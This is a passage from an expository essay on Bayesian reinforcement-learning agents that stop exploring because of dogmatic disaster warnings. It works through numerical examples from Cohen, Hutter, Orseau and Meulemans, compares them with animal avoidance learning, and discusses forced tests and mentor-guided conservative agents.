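A Bayesian agent can also stop testing when none of its hypotheses predicts a disaster. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on.

The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the switch never coming, 1/4 to its having come by step 0 (the first step), 1/12 to its coming at step 1, and less to each later step. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9.

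On the first step, a test is worthwhile. With probability 1/4 the agent finds the better action and earns 1 from then on. Otherwise it loses one payment of 0.5 and goes back to the safe action:

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

Never testing is worth 0.5. But suppose the agent tests at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every switch up to that step, and the probability that the switch never comes rises to 102/103, or about 99 per cent. Another test is then worth at most

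102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455

which is less than 0.5, so the agent never tests again. By the same arithmetic, a failed test at step 9 would already have been enough. If the switch comes at step 150, the agent will go on earning half of what it could for the rest of its existence.

This agent has made no obvious mistake. It had good evidence that the switch was unlikely, and it expected to lose more than it gained from each further test. Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable for such an agent to stop, partly because they prove that agents that never stop trying things run into serious trouble. The dogmatic agent, by contrast, may never test at all, and so have no evidence about what a departure would bring.

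| | Cohen and colleagues' agent | Dogmatic agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Why it doesn't test** | A test probably wastes half a point | A test probably ruins everything |
| **Where that belief came from** | The prior and a failed test | The prior alone |
| **What it may miss** | A change after its last test | Anything that was ever off the path of P |

Laurent Orseau proved that some version of this problem affects every Bayesian agent that keeps all computable worlds open, whatever its prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* presents the proof using a world where the safe action gives a reward of 0.5, while each attempt to explore gives no reward for so long that it takes up nearly all of the future the agent cares about. If the agent kept exploring, on-policy learning would teach it that its own policy was worth almost nothing at those moments. The safe action is always available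 and worth more, so the agent must eventually stop exploring. A second world is identical up to that point, but exploring later starts to give a higher reward. The agent cannot notice the difference, and from then on it falls short of the best policy by 0.5. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

So a better prior can remove the dogmatic warning, but it can't guarantee that a purely Bayesian agent will keep looking.

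### When the agent is part of the world it predicts

AIXI treats itself as separate from the world. It predicts observations and rewards, but not the actions it chooses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of embedded agents, which also predict their own actions. Each of an embedded agent's hypotheses describes a universe that contains the agent, so the agent is also uncertain about which policy it is running.

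They prove that dogmatic beliefs can hold these agents to a policy as well, even several agents at once. For any environment and any set of fixed policies, one for each agent, there are beliefs under which every agent's policy is its best choice and nothing it observes contradicts what it believes. The result depends on the agents not knowing how rewards work. Players who know the payoffs of a game can't believe that an unusual move will leave them worse off than the payoffs allow, but an agent that has to learn the rewards can believe almost anything about the actions it avoids.

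Embedding can also make the problem worse, because an embedded agent's departure is itself evidence about which universe it lives in. AIXI doesn't change the weight it gives the warning until it has departed and seen the result.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent assigns a probability of 99 per cent to a good universe and 1 per cent to a bad one, where departing from P brings nothing. An agent like this one departs from P once in a million steps in the good universe and once in a thousand in the bad one.

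To estimate the value of departing, the agent first calculates which universe it would probably be in if it departed. The odds are 0.01 × 0.001 for the bad universe against 0.99 × 0.000001 for the good one, so the bad universe is about 91 per cent likely. Departing is then worth at most 0.09. The bad universe started with a weight of only 1 per cent, but it dominates the estimate because departures are 1,000 times more common there.

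Each step that the agent follows P lowers the odds of the bad universe by only about a thousandth. If departures from P were rarer by the same factor in both universes, the odds would fall even more slowly. Meulemans and colleagues call the situation a "self-fulfilling trap".

Whether an agent should reason this way is debatable. Departing doesn't turn a good universe into a bad one, so a *causal* decision theorist would say that the agent should consider only what its choice brings about and ignore what it reveals. Meulemans and colleagues defend the *evidential* approach, in which an agent picks the action it would most like to learn it had taken. This lets identical agents cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, since each can take its own cooperation as evidence that the other will cooperate. The trap is a drawback of the same reasoning. They leave adapting exploration methods for embedded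 agents to future work.

### The dog and the agent

Solomon and Wynne's dogs and the dogmatic agent both avoid an action and so learn nothing about its outcome, but they are less alike than this suggests.

| | Dog with the current off | Dogmatic agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Source of the warning** | Shocks it received | The prior, before any experience |
| **Was the warning ever true?** | Yes, until the experimenter switched off the current | It need not have been |
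| **What it loses by staying away** | The small effort of a jump | Possibly almost all the reward there is |
| **What happens to the warning meanwhile** | Fear of the signal can fade | The weight stays the same |
| **What produces each action** | Perhaps expectation, perhaps habit | A fresh calculation |
| **Accidental tests** | A slow jump now and then | None |

The dog's fear was once justified, but the dogmatic agent's warning could be false throughout and did not have to come from experience. Many patients are somewhere in between. Someone who believes that an unfinished ritual will kill a relative has usually never seen this happen, but may have got the idea from a story, a parent or a frightening coincidence.

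The dog also keeps seeing the light, so its fear can weaken even while it avoids the shock, as happened with Kamin's rats. The agent has no separate fear that could wear off. Its caution is just the low value it calculates for departing, and it gives the warning the same weight each time.

The comparison is weaker still if the dog is jumping out of habit. Most of the punished dogs kept jumping into the shock, but a dogmatic agent would abandon its policy once that policy earned close to nothing, because it would calculate that it had little to lose.

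An avoiding animal and a Bayesian agent can both have an expectation that affects their choices without being tested by them. The agent changes the weight it gives a hypothesis only according to how well the hypothesis predicted what happened. But its choices depend on what the hypothesis predicts about every option, including those it turns down. If the agent overrates the right-hand corridor, it soon discovers the mistake because it goes that way.

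A disaster warning affects behaviour only by keeping the agent out of the one situation where the warning could prove false. Suppose that under M, P is worth 0.3 and some departure from it is worth 0.9. Without a warning, the agent departs. A warning with a weight of 0.952 leaves the value of P at 0.3 but lowers the value of the departure to 0.043, so the agent stays with P, and everything it then observes matches the warning's predictions. The dog's expectation of a shock goes untested in the same way, but only as long as the dog never misses a jump.

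## What could dislodge a false warning in an agent, and what if the warning is true?

Baum ended his rats' avoidance by removing the ledge they jumped to. Avoidance can also end in other ways, and each has a counterpart for an agent that sticks to one policy because of a disaster warning.

| In animals and people | In an agent | Warnings that survive | What happens if the warning is true |
|---|---|---|---|
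| **Blocking the response** | Someone makes the agent take the avoided action (a forced test) | Those that put the disaster later | The agent suffers the disaster |
| **Practising somewhere safe** | The agent takes the action in a simulation | Those that apply only to the real situation | The simulation reveals the danger only if its builders included it |
| **Watching someone else** | The agent sees another agent take the action | Those that apply only to the watcher | The other agent suffers the disaster |
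| **Making avoidance costly** | A penalty lowers the reward for staying | All of them, until the agent leaves | The penalty drives the agent into the disaster |
| **Being told** | A trusted source reports that the action is safe | Those on which the source is mistaken or lying | A well-informed source won't give the reassurance |

### What the warning already predicts

Leike and Hutter's dogmatic warning is especially hard to dislodge, because its predictions match those of the ordinary mixture M for as long as the agent follows its policy P. They match on everything the agent sees, including other agents, simulations and messages.

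Suppose the agent stays on P and sees a hundred other agents depart from it and do well. M may come to predict that departing goes well. But the warning gave these observations the same probability as M did, so the warning's weight stays at 0.952, and the agent still values its own departure at no more than 0.048. Reassurance from a trusted source and a simulation that the agent only watches fail for the same reason.

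A forced test does work on this warning, because any reward above 0 afterwards refutes it. Forcing could also help the embedded agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe, which treat their own departures as evidence about their universe. In the earlier example, choosing to depart raised the probability of a bad universe from 1 per cent to 91 per cent. If an outsider imposes the departure, and would do so equally often in either universe, the probability should stay at 1 per cent, provided the agent knows that somebody else made the move.

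Penalizing avoidance can also free a dogmatic agent, but the penalty has to last long enough. Suppose, as before, that P earns 0.3 and the agent values a departure at 0.043. Someone then cancels P's reward for ten steps, and the agent knows when the reward will return. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, P is still worth 0.9¹⁰ × 0.3, or about 0.105, so the agent waits. A 20-step penalty would lower this to 0.036, and the agent would leave. For a more patient agent, with a factor of 0.99, the penalty has to last 194 steps.

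When the agent leaves, it is still 95 per cent sure that disaster will follow. The penalty has changed its behaviour but given it no evidence about the warning. It gets that evidence only from what happens after it leaves.

### Narrower warnings

Most warnings are easier to refute than the dogmatic one. If an agent believes that the right-hand corridor kills everyone who enters, a single visitor who comes back unharmed refutes it. The agent may then conclude that the corridor kills only agents of its own kind, or only those without the visitor's training. So it learns most from watching an agent like itself enter without special precautions.

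A report that it is safe to depart from P is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. If the agent giving the report has also always followed P, it knows no more than the listener about what would happen if either departed from it. More reports from such agents, even sincere ones, would add no evidence.

Testing a warning in simulation raises the problem of renewal. A rat that has learned a tone is harmless in one chamber fears it again in another. Suppose an agent assigns a 90 per cent probability to the corridor being dangerous everywhere, 2 per cent to its being dangerous only in reality and 8 per cent to its being safe. If any danger in the simulation would always show itself, one harmless simulated trip rules out the first possibility. The probability that the real corridor is dangerous is then 20 per cent, and a thousand more simulated trips would not change it. Only a real trip,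 or evidence that the simulation matches reality, can lower it.

In an exact Bayesian agent, a hypothesis whose weight has reached 0 stays there, so if the agent is cautious in the real corridor after the simulation, the cause is a warning that the simulation never tested. Renewal in a rat probably works differently, because the rat seems to keep its old lesson alongside the new one.

### A disaster that comes later

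A warning can also survive a forced test by putting the disaster off. Consider a whole family of warnings, one for each whole number d, which predict disaster d steps after the agent's first departure. Suppose that, if the danger is real, the warning for step d has this share of the probability:

share of the warning for step d = 1/(d(d + 1))

The first warning gets a share of 1/2, the second 1/6 and the third 1/12. The shares add up to 1 because the dth share is 1/d − 1/(d + 1), so every term except the first cancels in the sum. For the same reason, the warnings for steps after T have a combined share of 1/(T + 1).

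When someone forces the agent to depart and nothing bad happens for T steps, this refutes every warning of harm by step T and leaves the others as they were. If the agent started with odds of 99 to 1 that the danger was real, the odds are now 99/(T + 1) to 1.

For comparison, the last column of the table shows an agent that also starts with odds of 99 to 1 but thinks a real danger would have a 10 per cent chance of striking at each step.

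| Quiet steps | Share of warnings left | Odds of danger | Belief in danger | Belief if the risk is 10% a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 99 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| **1** | 1/2 | 49.5 to 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| **10** | 1/11 | 9 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| **99** | 1/100 | 0.99 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.003 |
| **9,800** | 1/9,801 | 0.01 to 1 | 0.01 | Almost 0 |

After ten quiet steps the first agent is still 90 per cent sure of the danger. It needs 99 to reach about even odds and 9,800 to get down to 1 per cent. The second agent learns more slowly at first but is almost certain it is safe after 99 steps. The first agent's remaining warnings all predicted a long quiet period, so each further quiet step is weaker evidence against them.

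However, the first agent may stop being cautious well before it loses its belief in the danger. If the danger is real and 99 steps have been quiet, the chance of disaster in the next ten steps is 10/110, or about 9 per cent. The agent thinks the danger has about an even chance of being real, so it puts the overall risk at 4.5 per cent. An agent that cares only about the next ten steps could reasonably accept that risk, even though it still thinks disaster is as likely as not in the long run.

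A similar family of warnings could count departures, with one predicting disaster on the second, another on the third, and so on. Waiting would teach the agent nothing about these warnings, and somebody would have to force it to depart repeatedly. No finite test can refute every warning in either family, so the tester needs some other reason for deciding which delays are plausible.

### Agents that keep testing

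A designer could also build the forced tests into the agent. Leike and Hutter suggest adding an exploration component to AIXI, or making it optimistic. Cohen and colleagues describe one version based on Thompson sampling. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its weight, acts for a stretch of time as though that hypothesis were true, and then picks again.

Suppose the dogmatic warning has a weight of 0.952 and leaving P is the best choice under all the other hypotheses. The agent then has a 4.8 per cent chance of leaving each time it draws a hypothesis. It will take 21 draws on average to leave, and there is a 95 per cent chance that it will have left by the sixtieth. The warning can't prevent this, because the agent no longer weighs the threatened disaster against the possible gain.

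An agent is strongly *asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable world, the value of its policy approaches the best value available from wherever it has ended up. A Thompson sampling agent satisfies the weak version, which requires this only on average over time. No false warning can hold such an agent back for ever. But an agent that has fallen into an inescapable trap still counts as optimal if no policy could do any better from there.

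Cohen and colleagues proved that this guarantee is dangerous if the true world contains no "heaven", meaning a course of action whose value approaches the maximum. In such a world, with probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will reach a point where any given event has either happened or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if the agent will never again have a recognisable opportunity to give it even a small, fixed chance of happening.

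The event could be the agent's own destruction, so the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability before it could no longer seriously harm itself. They accept that the word doesn't suit a chess program.

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action n times and then never again, although it keeps getting the chance.
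2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the true one, except that the next try would bring the maximum reward for ever.
3. The agent never makes that try, so it has the same experiences in both worlds. In the second world it always falls short of what it could earn, which an asymptotically optimal agent can't do.
4. The agent must therefore keep trying every course of action. If one of them has a 1 per cent chance of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving is 37 per cent after 100 tries and 0.7 per cent after 500.

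In the second world, the agent is promised heaven instead of warned of disaster, and because the promise is never refuted, an asymptotically optimal agent tests the action for ever. As a child, one of the paper's authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and didn't try, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

The theorem doesn't specify when the disaster would happen, and it could be very far off. The theorem also applies only to agents that can't rule out any computable world in advance. An agent that already knew it couldn't fly would not need to keep jumping. An agent also faces no threat of destruction in a world where it can recover from every mistake. Much research on reinforcement learning assumes such a world, and Cohen and colleagues argue that this assumption has led people to neglect the danger.

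### Leaving the tests to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues' alternative is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The mentor could be a person or a program that people already trust. At each step, the mentor may pick the action, and this is more likely when Mentee expects to learn more from it. Otherwise, Mentee picks the action it expects to earn the most reward. Under a condition on how far ahead Mentee looks, the chance of deferring falls to 0 over time, and Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

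Mentee was tested on a grid of 100 squares, each with a 20 per cent chance of holding a trap. Once entered, a trap deducted 30 points on every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher on average than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of its steps.

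Mentee could explore safely because the mentor, like Baum, had information that the learner lacked. Mentee might still choose a harmful action on its own if it wrongly expected a good result.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, add protection against that mistake. Their agent collects hypotheses, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β (beta), such as 0.95. It then picks the policy whose worst outcome under any of these hypotheses is best.

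To decide whether to defer to its mentor, the agent draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get if both were true. It defers if that reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every action has a worst-case value of 0.

For a wide class of events, Cohen and Hutter prove a limit on the risk that the agent, acting without the mentor, will be the first to cause an event that has never happened before:

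chance that it never does so ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w

Here w is the starting weight of a particular disaster warning, which matches the true world until the event happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. No evidence from before the event can separate this warning from the truth. If β is high enough, the agent probably always keeps the warning among the hypotheses it considers, so its worst case for causing the event is a reward of 0. In Leike and Hutter's example, the agent was also trapped by a warning that evidence could not separate from the truth before the event.

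The designers don't need to list the disasters in advance, or even be able to recognise one. But w can be tiny, and if it is one in a million, a 99 per cent guarantee requires a β of 0.99999999.

False warnings get the same protection as true ones, and the agent relies on the mentor to remove them. Suppose, as before, that the dogmatic warning has a weight of 0.952, P earns 0.3, and β is 0.95. Suppose also that the agent knows the mentor would depart from P, and that M, treated as a single hypothesis, predicts that the mentor would earn 0.9. The agent draws M 4.8 per cent of the time, and the possible gain from deferring is then 0.6. If the random margin is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, as in one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the gain exceeds it 30 per cent of the time. The agent therefore defers on about 1.4 per cent of steps, or roughly once every 70 steps. The warning is ruled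 out the first time the mentor departs from P and earns something.

This agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and it asks for help less and less often. It can also do better than the mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 0.5, and the agent eventually picks the better action more than half the time.

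In return, the agent gives up most exploration. As β approaches 1, it becomes almost certain never to take an action the mentor would never take, even a harmless or rewarding one. A mentor with a false fear would pass it on to the agent. The mentor must also be someone who won't cause the catastrophe. Such a person is easier to find than one who can recognise every dangerous plan, because someone may avoid a complicated disaster simply by never thinking of it.

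The agent would need an impossible amount of computing unless it considered only very simple worlds. The performance results describe what eventually happens, with no limit on how long it takes.

### When is a forced test justified?

Forcing an agent to test a warning can be the quickest way to correct a false one, but if the warning is true, the test causes the harm that the agent was right to avoid. The tester can't determine from a long run of safe avoidance whether the warning is true.

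Baum could safely keep a rat on the grid because he had switched off the current. Someone who makes an agent explore an unfamiliar situation may not know that it is safe, so they need independent evidence, such as an understanding of how the harm would arise or the results of similar agents that have already taken the action.

How much evidence is needed depends on the stakes. If P earns 0.3, a departure would earn 0.9 and a disaster would earn 0, the test risks 0.3 to gain 0.6, so it is worth making if the tester puts the chance of disaster below two-thirds. But the scale from 0 to 1 is a theoretical convenience, and a real disaster may also harm people other than the agent. If the loss would be 1,000 times the gain, the chance of disaster has to be below about one in 1,000.

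When outcomes are reversible, the tester needs less evidence, because a mistake leads to only a few bad steps. Cohen and colleagues list exploration methods that limit the agent to actions it can probably return from, or to actions that probably lead to situations like those it has seen before. They compare this to parents trying to arrange things so that a child might break an arm but not a neck. The tester still has to check that there is a way back, because the warning may be that the way back will close.

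**Graded steps** help when a small exposure would cause a small harm, or at least a visible sign of trouble. The agent might go one metre into the right-hand corridor, come back and wait before going two. If the floor is weak only from the tenth metre on, nine safe trips give little evidence about the tenth. The wait should be as long as the longest delay before harm that the tester considers plausible. Waiting ten time steps after each trip is useful if harm normally shows within five, but not if it takes a thousand.

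These conditions can partly make up for one another. Because the current was off, Baum had little need to start with a short stay on the grid. A tester who knows less can still learn a good deal from small steps that the agent can undo. If the possible disaster is permanent, might come late and has never been studied, all three conditions fail, and the tester has no good grounds for forcing the agent to act. The agent may lose a large reward by staying with P, but the tester can look for better evidence in the meantime. Meulemans and colleagues call it "a critical open challenge" to find exploration methods that safely overcome dogmatic beliefs.
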